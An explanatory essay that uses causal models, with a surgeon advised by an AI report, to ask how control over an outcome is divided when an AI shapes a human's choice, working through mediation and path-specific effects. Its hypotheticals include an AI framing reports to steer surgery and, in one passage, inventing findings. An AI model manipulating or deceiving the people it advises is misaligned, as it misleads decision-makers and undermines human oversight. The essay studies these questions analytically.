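# Attributing control when one agent acts through another's decisions

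## The problem: an outcome that depends on a human choice the AI has shaped

Attributing control over an outcome means saying who steered it and how much. This is fairly easy when one agent acts alone or overpowers another, but hard when an agent gets a result through someone else's decision, as when a lobbyist persuades a minister or a doctor words a diagnosis so that the patient asks for the treatment the doctor prefers. Philosophers and lawyers argued about such cases long before artificial intelligence. AI safety researchers now study them because many AI systems only produce text, which changes nothing until a person reads it and acts.

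Suppose a surgeon uses a report written by an AI system to decide whether to operate. The AI is the adviser, the agent who influences a choice, and the surgeon is the decider, the agent who makes it. The operation happens if and only if she chooses it. The AI can write a plain report or a framed one. Both contain the same findings, but the wording of the framed report makes surgery look urgent. The surgeon operates with probability 0.3 after a plain report and 0.8 after a framed one.

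The numbers are invented, but this kind of effect is familiar. *Effects of Patient Portal Message Framing on Treatment Preferences and Expectations* describes a randomized survey in which American adults read differently worded messages about the same scan of torn knee cartilage. Those whose message referred to "damage" were more likely to prefer invasive treatment than those who read neutral wording or the word "degenerative". These were members of the public stating a preference, but physicians respond to framing too. *Flipping Patients and Frames* recounts a study by Amos Tversky and colleagues in which patients and Harvard physicians chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer, and changing the frame could change both groups' attitudes.

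Two observers could disagree about who controls whether the operation takes place. One names the surgeon, because there is no operation without her decision. The other points out that the AI changed the probability of surgery by 0.5 through its choice of words. Both have the facts right, and we can use a causal model to show why they do not contradict each other.

### The case as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that state how the variable's value depends on its direct causes and chance. The surgeon's case has three variables: the report R (0 for plain, 1 for framed), the choice C (1 if she decides to operate) and the operation O (1 if it happens). The model's graph has an arrow from R to C and another from C to O. It has no arrow from R to O because the report can affect whether the operation happens only through the surgeon's choice.

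Chance needs a place in the model as well. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, recommends keeping the equations themselves deterministic and gathering everything unmodelled into an outside variable. Call it U, and let it stand for whatever else bears on the decision that day, such as the patient's age or the surgeon's tiredness. If U is a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, two equations are enough:

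C = 1 if U ≤ 0.3 + 0.5R, and C = 0 otherwise

O = C

Halpern compares the equals sign in such equations to an assignment in a computer program, so the second line means that the choice determines the operation, not the reverse.

The equations are causal because of the rule for changing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that an intervention sets a variable to a value by overriding its usual equation and leaves every other equation unchanged. To intervene on the surgeon's choice, we replace the first equation with C = 0, as if a coin toss had decided for her. The operation then does not happen, whichever report the AI wrote. The report stays the same because changes pass only in the direction of the arrows. *Causation and Manipulability*, in the same encyclopedia, describes an intervention as a causal process from outside the system that has no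 essential connection with human action, so the term does not refer to manipulating a person.

An outcome depends counterfactually on a choice if it would have been different had the choice been different. The operation depends on the surgeon's choice in exactly this way, for every value of U and after either report. Writing "do" for an intervention, the effect of her choice is

P(O = 1 | do(C = 1)) − P(O = 1 | do(C = 0)) = 1 − 0 = 1.

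The same comparison for the report gives what Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls the total effect, the whole difference that one action rather than another makes to an outcome by all routes:

P(O = 1 | do(R = 1)) − P(O = 1 | do(R = 0)) = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

The two scores add up to 1.5, and nothing has gone wrong. They are not shares of a single quantity. The surgeon's score comes from a comparison in which an outside hand sets her choice, so that the report no longer matters. The AI's score comes from one in which she decides as she normally would. Other measures of causal contribution behave in the same way. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each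 of the six winning voters already decides the result and has responsibility 1, which makes a total of 6. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other votes must change first, and each voter has responsibility 1/6. A full score for the surgeon therefore takes nothing away from the AI. (How much of the AI's own effect runs through her choice is a separate calculation.)

The figure of 0.5 also depends on the choice of reference action. Pearl measures every effect against a reference value, and in the surgeon's case that is the plain report. Suppose she would operate half the time if she received no report. Measured against that baseline, the framed report has an effect of 0.3 and the plain report an effect of −0.2, though nobody's behavior has changed.

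Hospital records might not provide these numbers. If the AI tended to write framed reports about sicker patients, the surgeon would operate more often after framed reports even if the wording had no effect on her. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of this problem, in which a simulated agent looks for a reward in a T-shaped maze. When the reward was on the left, the agent went left with probability 0.996. When the researchers moved the reward independently of the rest of the maze, that probability fell to 0.536. The agent had been following the type of floor, which had always matched the reward's position in training. In the surgeon's case, the corresponding experiment would assign plain and framed reports at random.

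Even a perfect experiment would not show whether a surgeon who operated on a particular patient after reading the AI's framed report would have refused after a plain one. In the model above, she would have operated anyway whenever U was at most 0.3, so she would have refused in 0.5 of the 0.8, or 62.5% of such operations. But the same two probabilities fit other models. If urgent wording sometimes put her off when a plain report would have convinced her, the proportion could be as high as 87.5%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out David Lewis's theory, which treats chancy cases differently. For Lewis, it is enough that the chance of the event would have been much lower without the cause. If 0.3 and 0.8 are real chances, and not summaries of hidden facts about the surgeon's day, then on this theory the framed report is a cause of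 every operation that follows it.

### What an adviser can alter

Framing is only one way to influence a decider. An adviser can also inform, by supplying a fact the decider lacked, such as the result of a second scan, or persuade, by arguing about what the facts support. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) uses the term rational persuasion for deliberate influence by reason, evidence and sound argument. Framing changes how facts and arguments are described without changing the facts or arguments themselves. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* includes a simple example, in which experimenters told one group of participants an AI system's error rate and another group the percentage of its recommendations that were correct.

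All three change how the surgeon sees the situation but leave her with the same two options and the same consequences. Changing her incentives alters the consequences, for example through a bonus for each operation or a complaint to her superiors after each refusal. Removing options alters what she can choose. If the AI has cancelled every appointment for a follow-up scan, she can no longer wait and see. Force bypasses her choice, as when an AI can start a surgical robot by itself. That would add an arrow directly from the AI to the operation, and the equation O = C would no longer hold.

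The total effect does not distinguish between informing, persuading and framing. If one report raised the probability of surgery from 0.3 to 0.8 because the AI had found a tumour, and another did so with alarming adjectives, both would have the same graph and the same effect of 0.5, but most people would judge them very differently.

The line between framing and informing is not sharp. Psychologists usually define a framing effect as a difference in people's choices between two logically equivalent statements, and many treat it as a lapse in reasoning. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* disputes that logical equivalence is a general norm of rational behaviour. A surgeon who reads "urgent" may sensibly take the word as a sign of what the report's writer believes, in which case she has learned something from the wording. The article also reports Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's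 point that nobody can present options without framing them. If they are right, the plain report is also a frame, and calling it "plain" means only that it serves as the reference.

Manipulation is narrower than influence. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* defines it as intentional, covert influence that exploits weak points in how someone decides. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that emotional framing can sway a judgement through cues that have little to do with the merits of the argument. Whether the framed report is manipulation depends on facts that the probabilities don't capture, such as whether the surgeon knew how the AI chose its words.

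### Cause, control and blame

Discussions of such cases often run three questions together: who caused the outcome, who controlled it, and who is to blame for it.

A cause is something that made a difference to what happened. The report can be a cause of the operation by influencing the decision, which is also a cause. Control concerns what an agent is able to bring about, whether or not the agent does so. A power cut that stops an operation causes the cancellation but has no control over anything. A surgeon who declines to operate has not caused an operation, but she may have had full control over whether one took place.

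Blame also depends on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The doctor may bear the full degree of responsibility for the death and still not deserve blame if he had no idea the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure (though a court may ask what he should have known). They also describe a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets is the only cause of the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the alternatives open to the agent out of these definitions, so the definitions don't fully account for moral blame.

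People's judgements of blame can change even when the causes of a harm stay much the same. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* reports a survey experiment in which participants read about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on the dose of chemotherapy for a cancer patient. In every version, the physician made the decision and the patient was harmed. The finding that following the advice can reduce liability is therefore about blame, and it does not show that physicians who follow advice have less control over the dose.

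### Control without a settled definition

Of the three words, "control" is the least settled. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who write at length about losing control to AI often do not define control. They collect differing definitions from other fields, including a military one, a commander's authority over subordinate organisations, and one from a control engineering textbook, making an output behave as desired by manipulating an input. The military definition fits the surgeon better, since the surgeon has the authority, but the engineering definition fits the AI rather well, since the AI can change the output through its choice of wording, which is the input.

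Chin and colleagues propose defining control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They add that one can control others indirectly, through constraints and incentives. Under this definition, whether the surgeon has control depends on her goal. She achieves it every time if it is to operate, but if it is the patient's recovery and the framed report has led her into needless surgery, she is failing without noticing. If the AI's goal is surgery, it succeeds eight times in ten, and Chin and colleagues hold that whether this is reliable enough depends on the context.

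Two other recent accounts differ on the same case. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) summarises "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, as oversight with adequate awareness, room to decide and a capacity to intervene. The surgeon has room to decide and can intervene, but her awareness may not be adequate. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures a person's power by the range of goals the person can attain, so someone who can secure any one of k goals has power log₂ k. If the surgeon's two goals are surgery and no surgery, and she can secure either, her power is log₂ 2 = 1 after both reports.

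Oberman (2026) gets a much lower figure in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, which models a person who follows the adviser's message some of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. If we take the plain report as what the surgeon would have done anyway, a message in favour of surgery can change only the 0.7 of cases in which she would have refused. To raise the probability of surgery from 0.3 to 0.8, she must follow the message in 5/7 of those cases. Oberman defines the human's power as what the person can guarantee no matter what the adviser says, and a surgeon determined to refuse could then guarantee a refusal with a probability of only 2/7. As long as the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, more influence never raises this guarantee. Oberman measures the adviser's power differently, by how far it can change events from what would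 have happened without it, so even within this model the two powers are not shares of a fixed total.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) makes the adviser's conduct part of what control means. Its example is a chatbot trained to keep a user talking. The user is in control only if the chatbot stops when told to and has not inappropriately influenced the user's decision about whether to say so. In the surgeon's case, the equation O = C shows that the obedience condition is met, but it leaves open whether the framing was an inappropriate influence.

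The central question is therefore whether an outcome that depends on a human choice should count as under human control when an AI has shaped that choice. The first of two simple answers is that the human's choice settles the matter. On this view, the surgeon controlled the operation, whatever she had been reading, because she could have refused and her refusal would have been final. Oberman finds the same idea in the "boxing" tradition of AI safety, which tries to make a system safe by only letting it answer questions, on the ground that people are always free to ignore the answers.

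The other simple answer is that the AI's influence cancels the human's control. Its supporters can start from a remark in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that placing a human in the chain of decision does not by itself establish control, since a person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it. They then go much further than the paper does, arguing that if the framed report moved the surgeon to operate, the AI had control and her decision was only the means by which it got its way.

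## Direct and indirect effects: how much of the AI's effect runs through the human's choice

Both answers concern an outcome that the AI could affect only through the surgeon, so the report's whole effect of 0.5 ran through her choice. Few outcomes that matter to patients are like this. An AI can affect a patient's recovery, for example, in ways that the surgeon never decides on.

Suppose the AI also writes the aftercare plan, and the framed report comes with a more intensive plan than the plain one. The surgeon still decides only whether to operate. Let Y be 1 if the patient recovers. The graph now has two routes from the report to recovery: R → C → Y, through her choice, and R → Y, through the aftercare. (We can leave out the operation, which always matches her choice.) The probabilities of recovery are again invented:

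| | No operation | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report, ordinary aftercare | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Framed report, intensive aftercare | 0.3 | 0.9 |

As before, she operates with probability 0.3 after the plain report and 0.8 after the framed one. In this version, surgery helps the patient, and helps much more when intensive aftercare follows.

The surgeon's choice is a mediator, a variable on a causal path from an action to an outcome. In statistics, mediation analysis divides an effect into the part that passes through a mediator and the part that does not. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2018) gives the example of HIV drugs, whose overall effect includes both their chemical effect and an effect that depends on how reliably patients take their doses.

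### Controlled and natural effects

The simplest way to isolate the direct route is to block the other one. We set the surgeon's choice by hand to some value c and compare the two reports. The result is the controlled direct effect:

CDE(c) = E[Y(1, c)] − E[Y(0, c)]

Here Y(r, c) is the patient's recovery when we set the report to r and the choice to c, and E is the average over patients, which for a yes-or-no outcome is its probability. If we forbid the operation, the framed report raises the probability of recovery by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If we require the operation, it raises the probability by 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Each choice therefore has its own controlled direct effect. There is no controlled indirect effect because, as Pearl points out, holding variables constant cannot block the direct path while leaving the indirect path open.

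A controlled effect describes a hospital where somebody has taken the decision away from the surgeon. To learn how much of the AI's effect passes through her as she really decides, we need her own choices. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, took up the problem of separating the two routes. They defined a "pure" direct effect, which holds the mediator at whatever value it would have had without the exposure. Pearl adopted the definition nine years later but called the effect "natural". *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that the new name emphasises that the mediator can vary from person to person as it naturally would. In the surgeon's case, with C(r) for the choice she would make after report r, the natural direct effect is

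NDE = E[Y(1, C(0))] − E[Y(0, C(0))].

We switch from the plain report to the framed one, with its intensive aftercare, but every patient gets the decision that the surgeon would have made after the plain report. Pearl's natural indirect effect does the reverse:

NIE = E[Y(0, C(1))] − E[Y(0, C(0))].

The patient keeps the plain report's ordinary aftercare, and only the surgeon's choice changes, to what it would have been after the framed report.

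One of Pearl's examples shows how far controlled and natural direct effects can differ. A drug gives a patient headaches, so he takes aspirin if and only if he is on the drug. The drug works only with aspirin. Its controlled direct effect, with aspirin supplied, is positive. Its natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug he would have taken no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive because it describes what would happen under a rule about aspirin, and the natural effect descriptive because it takes people's habits as they are.

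Another of his examples is close to the relation between adviser and decider. A firm is considering whether to conceal a decision from a competitor. The natural direct effect is what the decision would achieve if the competitor did not react. The firm could also bluff, letting the competitor believe it has made the decision while secretly ordering its own staff to ignore it. The natural indirect effect is what the bluff would achieve, all of it through the competitor's choice.

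### One report, and the choice she would have made after the other

The expression Y(1, C(0)) is a nested counterfactual, meaning that it contains one "what if" inside another. Take a day when the chance term U in the surgeon's equation, C = 1 if U ≤ 0.3 + 0.5R, is 0.5. She would refuse to operate after the plain report, because 0.5 is more than 0.3, but would operate after the framed report, because 0.5 is less than 0.8. Y(1, C(0)) is then the outcome the patient would have with the framed report's intensive aftercare but no operation. This combination will not occur on such a day if the surgeon is left to decide, because she operates whenever the AI writes the framed report.

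To average over all days, we take the recovery probabilities that go with the framed report and weight them by how often she makes each choice after the plain one:

E[Y(1, C(0))] = Σ E[Y | R = 1, C = c] × P(C = c | R = 0), summing over both values of c.

This is the mediation formula. It is valid only under some strong assumptions, but let us grant them for the moment and do the sums. The example needs four averages:

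E[Y(0, C(0))] = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26

E[Y(1, C(1))] = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78

E[Y(1, C(0))] = 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.48

E[Y(0, C(1))] = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.36

Patients recover 26% of the time if the AI writes plain reports and 78% of the time if it writes framed ones, so the total effect is 0.52. The natural direct effect is 0.48 − 0.26 = 0.22, and the natural indirect effect is 0.36 − 0.26 = 0.10. They sum to 0.32, which is 0.20 less than the total effect.

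### Where the missing 0.20 belongs

The missing part is the interaction between the two routes. An operation raises the chance of recovery by 0.2 with ordinary aftercare and by 0.6 with intensive aftercare, a difference of 0.4. In half of all cases, the framed report causes an operation that would not otherwise have happened, so the interaction adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to the chance of recovery. This gain requires both that the surgeon changes her mind and that the patient gets the better aftercare.

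If we want two parts that add up to 0.52, we have to put the interaction in one of them. Imagine moving from the plain report to the framed one in two steps:

| Order of the steps | Gain from aftercare | Gain from the surgeon's choices | Share through the surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aftercare changes first | 0.22 | 0.30 | 58% |
| Choices change first | 0.42 | 0.10 | 19% |

The interaction is counted as part of the effect of whichever change is made second. The case gives no basis for choosing an order, since the AI's report starts both changes at once. Pearl proves more generally that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the opposite change, from framed back to plain. Here the direct effect is 0.22 and the opposite indirect effect is −0.30, so the total is 0.22 + 0.30 = 0.52. The two shares therefore differ because they start from different reports.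 Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, note that the two divisions agree when there is no interaction and generally disagree when there is.

Published definitions of direct and indirect effects follow different conventions. In this example, Pearl's definitions give a direct effect of 0.22 and a natural indirect effect of 0.10, and he accepts that the two need not add up to the total effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) keeps Pearl's direct effect but measures the indirect effect with the new treatment in place, which gives 0.30. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* instead includes the interaction in the direct effect, which gives a direct effect of 0.42 and an indirect effect of 0.10. All three conventions are sound, but a reader who doesn't know which one a result uses could misjudge the indirect effect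 by a factor of three.

A claim that "x per cent" of an outcome was the AI's doing has no definite meaning until it specifies the reference report (as for the total effect), how interaction is treated, and whether effects through the surgeon's decisions count. If "the AI's doing" means only the effect of its report that does not go through the surgeon, the figure is 42% under one convention for interaction and 81% under the other. The remainder is the effect the AI's report had through her decisions, so it should not be read as the surgeon's doing. If the AI is credited with everything its report changed, it accounts for the full 0.52, and the division into direct and indirect effects does not matter.

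Percentages can't meaningfully divide the total effect between the direct and indirect routes when the two effects have opposite signs. Pearl cites the old example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also reduces clots indirectly by preventing pregnancy, which can cause them. If the direct effect were 5 extra cases in some population and the indirect effect 4 fewer, the total would be 1 extra case, and the direct route would account for 500% of it.

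### Finer decompositions

One reply is to stop forcing the interaction into either route. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele has proposed reporting it separately, which gives three parts: 0.22, 0.10 and 0.20. A further division produces four, which Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, list as the controlled direct effect, reference interaction, mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect. In the recovery example they are:

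- **Controlled direct effect, 0.10.** The gain from intensive aftercare if nobody had an operation.
- **Reference interaction, 0.12.** The further gain from intensive aftercare for patients whom the surgeon would have operated on anyway (0.4 × 0.3).
- **Mediated interaction, 0.20.** The further gain for patients who have an operation only because of the framed report (0.4 × 0.5).
- **Pure indirect effect, 0.10.** The gain from those additional operations if ordinary aftercare had followed (0.2 × 0.5).

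The natural direct effect of 0.22 is the sum of the first two items. Ikram and VanderWeele argue that mediated interaction can carry useful clinical information, though they observe that statisticians often regard it as a nuisance. It may be the most interesting of the four for questions about control. It measures what the AI gained by both steering a decision and arranging the conditions under which that decision would be useful.

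The finer decomposition makes the disagreement visible, and publishing all four numbers lets readers add them up as they like, but it doesn't settle which sum a court or a safety team should use. It also depends on its own reference point, which here is "no operation". With "operation" as the baseline, the controlled direct effect is 0.50 and the reference interaction is −0.28, while the other two parts stay the same. How much of the AI's effect would vanish if the surgeon lost her discretion likewise depends on which choice is imposed. If the hospital banned the operation, 0.42 of the 0.52 would vanish, compared with only 0.02 if it made the operation compulsory.

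### What an experiment on the advice can show

The figures above assume that we know the probabilities in the table and can combine them freely. If the hospital assigned plain and framed reports at random, it could estimate the report's effect on the surgeon's choice (0.3 against 0.8) and its total effect on recovery (0.26 against 0.78). But Robins and Greenland show that this experiment cannot separate the direct effect from the indirect one without special assumptions, and neither can a crossover trial, in which each participant receives both exposures in turn.

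The difficulty is that the lottery assigns only the reports, and the surgeon still chooses whom to operate on. Suppose surgery has no effect on recovery, but she is good at identifying patients who will do well. After the plain report, she operates on the most promising 30%, of whom 40% recover, compared with 20% of the rest. After the framed report, she operates on the most promising 80%, of whom 90% recover with intensive aftercare, compared with 30% of the rest. The hospital's records would match the table exactly. But the indirect effect would be zero, because changing her choice would not change any patient's recovery, and the entire 0.52 would come from the aftercare.

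In this story the patient's underlying health is a hidden common cause of the choice and the outcome. To rule out such causes, researchers must either measure them all and compare patients who match on them, or randomise the operation as well. They also need cases of both choices after each report, among every kind of patient. It is not enough to compare the patients in the two groups who had operations. Robins and Greenland warn that adjusting for the intermediate variable, the usual method when they wrote, can bias the estimate of the direct effect.

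A common cause that the report itself influences creates a harder problem. Suppose the framed report frightens the patient, and fear both prompts the surgeon to operate and slows recovery. The surgeon's choice after the plain report depends on how frightened the patient would have been by that report, while recovery after the framed report depends on the fear that the framed report causes. These two levels of fear are presumably related, but nobody can observe both in the same patient. Andrews and Didelez (2020) explain in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* that in such cases the data do not in general determine the natural effects, even if researchers perfectly measure the intermediate variable, which here is fear.

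### The assumption that links two worlds

Now let the hospital run a better trial, in which a lottery decides both the report and the operation. This establishes the four recovery probabilities and with them both controlled direct effects. The natural effects remain out of reach, because the mediation formula multiplies recovery probabilities from a world with the framed report by choice probabilities from a world with the plain one. That is legitimate if

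Y(1, c) is independent of C(0), for each choice c,

either among all patients or among patients who share the same measured characteristics. In words, knowing what the surgeon would have decided after the plain report must tell us nothing about how the patient would fare after the framed report with a given choice. The indirect effect of 0.10 needs the mirror image, with the two reports exchanged. This is the cross-world independence assumption. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) states the trouble with it plainly: randomisation cannot enforce it and data cannot falsify it.

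Andrews and Didelez construct a case in which the assumption fails even though choice and outcome have no ordinary common cause. An investigator asks how much of the benefit of knee replacement on quality of life comes from faster walking. In the example, a genetic marker damages natural knees and also makes surgical wounds scar badly. Without surgery, the marker slows walking but causes no surgical scars. With surgery, it causes scars but cannot slow walking, because the joint is artificial. The marker does not affect both walking and quality of life by separate routes in either group, so an investigator who looked for ordinary confounding would find none. Yet a patient's walking speed without surgery is related to the same patient's quality of life after it. The marker is hypothetical, though Andrews and Didelez cite evidence that genes influence both walking speed and scarring.

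Something similar could happen in the surgeon's case. Suppose some patients tolerate exercise badly. After a plain report, the surgeon takes this into account and tends not to operate on them, but after a framed report, the talk of urgency makes her overlook it. Suppose also that the intensive aftercare consists of hard exercise, which these patients cannot manage, while the ordinary aftercare suits everyone. Poor tolerance then affects her choice only after a plain report, and it affects recovery only after a framed one. The mediation formula would miss that the patients she would not have operated on after a plain report are the same ones who would do badly with the framed report's aftercare.

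The mediation formula's estimate could be far off if the cross-world assumption fails. Andrews and Didelez give bounds on the natural direct effect that hold without that assumption. In the recovery example, these bounds allow a direct effect anywhere from −0.06 to 0.34, where the mediation formula gave 0.22. The indirect effect is the rest of the 0.52 total, so it could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.58. These ranges would be just as wide in a trial with infinitely many patients.

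Whether to accept cross-world independence depends partly on one's idea of a causal model. In the kind Pearl favours, each equation has its own independent chance term, so cross-world independence follows for a graph as simple as this one. It does not follow from James Robins's models, which assume independence only within a single intervention. *Causal Inference* (2025) counts 104 constraints that Pearl's independent chance terms add to those of Robins's models in one small example. Researchers need none of these extra constraints to estimate the average effect of a treatment.

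### Are cross-world quantities worth having?

The epidemiologists Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014) argue in *Mediation misgivings* that natural effects are not worth estimating because they combine states that can never occur together, rest on an untestable assumption, and do not correspond to any policy. For example, women on hormone replacement therapy see doctors more often, so they have more mammograms, and doctors detect more of their breast cancers. A health service can offer mammograms to any group, but it cannot give each untreated woman the mammograms she would have had on the therapy. Naimi and colleagues recommend estimating controlled direct effects instead.

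Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, describe a more philosophical version of the complaint, that a claim no experiment could refute is not scientific. They do not fully endorse it, since many experiments on ordinary causal effects are also unethical or impractical. They also recall the one procedure that would reveal a nested counterfactual. An experimenter would give the surgeon the plain report, note her decision, return her and the patient to their original state, and then give her the framed report while imposing the decision already noted. Nobody can do this with people, but researchers could do it with a software decider in a simulation they can reset, so the objection has less force when both adviser and decider are programs.

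Pearl answered by describing a case where the quantity matters and an experiment can measure it. Suppose a manufacturer plans a nicotine-free cigarette. Nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in smoke do not affect blood pressure. The rate of heart attacks among smokers of the new cigarette is then a nested counterfactual: the rate if they smoked ordinary cigarettes but had the blood pressure they would have had as non-smokers. Robins and Richardson show that this example implicitly adds to the model by splitting smoking into two components that could be varied separately. Once the new cigarettes exist, an ordinary trial can check the prediction. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops this idea into a theory of mediation that needs neither cross-world counterfactuals nor interventions on the mediator.

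The surgeon's hospital could apply the same idea by separating the report's wording from its aftercare plan. It would randomly assign the four combinations of wording and plan and leave every decision to the surgeon. If the wording affects recovery only through her choice, and the plan does not affect her choice, the mediation formula predicts that changing the wording would raise the recovery rate by 0.10 under ordinary aftercare (from 0.26 to 0.36) and by 0.30 under intensive aftercare (from 0.48 to 0.78). The experiment would measure both increases, so the disagreement over interaction does not come from a lack of data. Nabi and Benkeser caution that such a split is credible in carefully engineered settings, such as trials of vaccines with distinct components, and more contentious elsewhere. An AI's report is about as engineered as a treatment can be, but the assumptions could still fail.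 For example, a patient who reads the urgent wording may worry and recover more slowly, whatever the surgeon chooses.

Other replies change the quantity. An interventional effect replaces the surgeon's would-be decision about each patient with a random draw that has the same overall frequency. The hospital would provide intensive aftercare and operate on 30% of patients by lottery. This requires no cross-world assumption, but Nabi and Benkeser note that the effect need not describe how the treatment works, and that doctors would rarely adopt such a scheme. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) uses such a draw to define its "natural direct effect", and Robins and Richardson object that this gives an established name to a different quantity. The substitution is a drawback for questions of control, because a lottery that matches how often the surgeon operates does not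 reflect her judgement about any particular patient.

Nabi and Benkeser suggest another solution, which rests on two assumptions. The first is that some fact fixed before the report arrives determines whether the surgeon would refuse after a plain report. The second is that the framed report can turn refusals into operations but never the reverse. The nested counterfactual then becomes a weighted average of ordinary quantities, each from a single world. If researchers can record the fact, they can test some of the implications of these assumptions. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that such conditions are plausible in most settings. A decision that the surgeon wrote down before reading anything might come close to being such a fact.

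Natural effects are still widely used despite the criticism. *Evaluating causal indirect effects when mediators are left-censored by assay limit* (2026) defends them as descriptive quantities, not prescriptive ones. Descriptive quantities suit attribution, which usually concerns past events, so the complaint that natural effects correspond to no policy matters much less here. Controlled direct effects cannot replace them, because they measure what the report would do if the surgeon did not decide. The complaint about testing is more serious. A developer whom a court held liable based on an indirect effect could fairly ask for evidence that the cross-world assumption was true. Without an experiment that separates the components of the report, no one could provide that evidence.

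### True reports and false ones

Even if we grant every assumption and agree on where to put the interaction, the indirect effect, like the total effect, does not depend on how the report changed the surgeon's mind. Suppose that in one hospital the framed report calls surgery urgent because the AI has found signs that the patient is getting worse. In another, the AI has invented those signs, but the patients happen to benefit from surgery for a different reason. If the probabilities in both hospitals match the example, the indirect effect is 0.10 in both, even though the AI lied in the second.

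## Path-specific effects: separating what a message says from how it is framed

The indirect effect combines everything the report does through the surgeon's choice into a single quantity. To find out how much comes from the report's findings and how much from its wording, we need path-specific effects. A path-specific effect is the part of an action's effect that travels along chosen arrows of a causal graph.

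Courts already ask about single causal routes. Pearl cites an American ruling on employment discrimination in which the deciding question was whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and everything else been the same. That question covers only the direct route from race to the employer's decision, not any route through the employee's qualifications.

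### Choosing which arrows carry the new report

Suppose the AI can write either a plain report or an urgent one that differs from it in two ways. The urgent report adds a finding, that a second scan shows the damage spreading, and it describes everything in alarming terms. Let K be 1 if the report contains the extra finding, and let F be 1 if the wording is alarming. There are now two routes from the report to the surgeon's choice, R → K → C and R → F → C. She operates with these (invented) probabilities:

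| | Plain wording | Alarming wording |
|---|---|---|
| Original findings | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Extra finding | 0.6 | 0.8 |

As an equation, C = 1 if U ≤ 0.3 + 0.3K + 0.2F, where U is again a chance term between 0 and 1.

In Pearl's construction, we first choose which arrows to keep. For every other arrow, we calculate the value it would carry if the AI wrote the plain report, and fix that value as a constant in the equations. Then we switch the report from plain to urgent and calculate the total effect in the modified model. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) describes the same idea, for treatments in general, as turning the treatment off along every route except the chosen ones.

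To measure the effect of content, we choose the arrows R → K and K → C. The plain report would give F = 0, so the surgeon's equation becomes C = 1 if U ≤ 0.3 + 0.3K. Switching the report now raises the probability of surgery from 0.3 to 0.6:

E[C(K(1), F(0))] − E[C(K(0), F(0))] = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

The same procedure applied to framing, with K held at 0, gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The two effects add up to the total effect of 0.5.

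The natural direct and indirect effects are special cases of path-specific effects. In the recovery example, choosing only the arrow from the report to recovery gives the natural direct effect, and choosing every arrow except that one gives the natural indirect effect. Choosing all the arrows gives the total effect.

Pearl's method blocks arrows because holding variables constant would often block too much. In his example, X affects Z and W, Z affects W, and both Z and W affect Y. To isolate the route X → Z → W → Y, we keep the inputs along the arrows X → W and Z → Y at their reference values. Holding Z or W constant would block the route itself, because the effect passes through both.

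Path-specific effects can also guide decisions. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* develops a method for choosing each HIV patient's treatment by its chemical effect alone, with adherence held at a reference level. Developers could similarly train an AI on only the effect its actions have along one path.

Like the indirect effect, the content route does not distinguish true findings from false ones. To separate them, we would have to split K into true and false findings and give each its own arrow.

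### When framing works only alongside content

Now suppose that alarming wording has no effect unless the findings are also alarming. The probability of surgery with alarming wording and the original findings falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the other three probabilities stay the same.

If we change the content first, the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and alarming wording then raises it to 0.8. Content accounts for 0.3 of the increase and framing for 0.2. If we change the framing first, the probability stays at 0.3 until we add the finding, which then accounts for the whole increase of 0.5. Framing therefore accounts for either 40% of the effect or none of it, depending on the order.

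The interaction problem from the recovery example also arises within the part of the effect that passes through the surgeon. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* distinguishes a "pure" path-specific effect, in which the other routes stay at their reference values, from a "total" one, in which they have already changed. Pearl's definition gives the pure effects, which are 0.3 for content and 0 for framing, and leaves the remaining 0.2 unassigned. The total effect of framing is 0.2.

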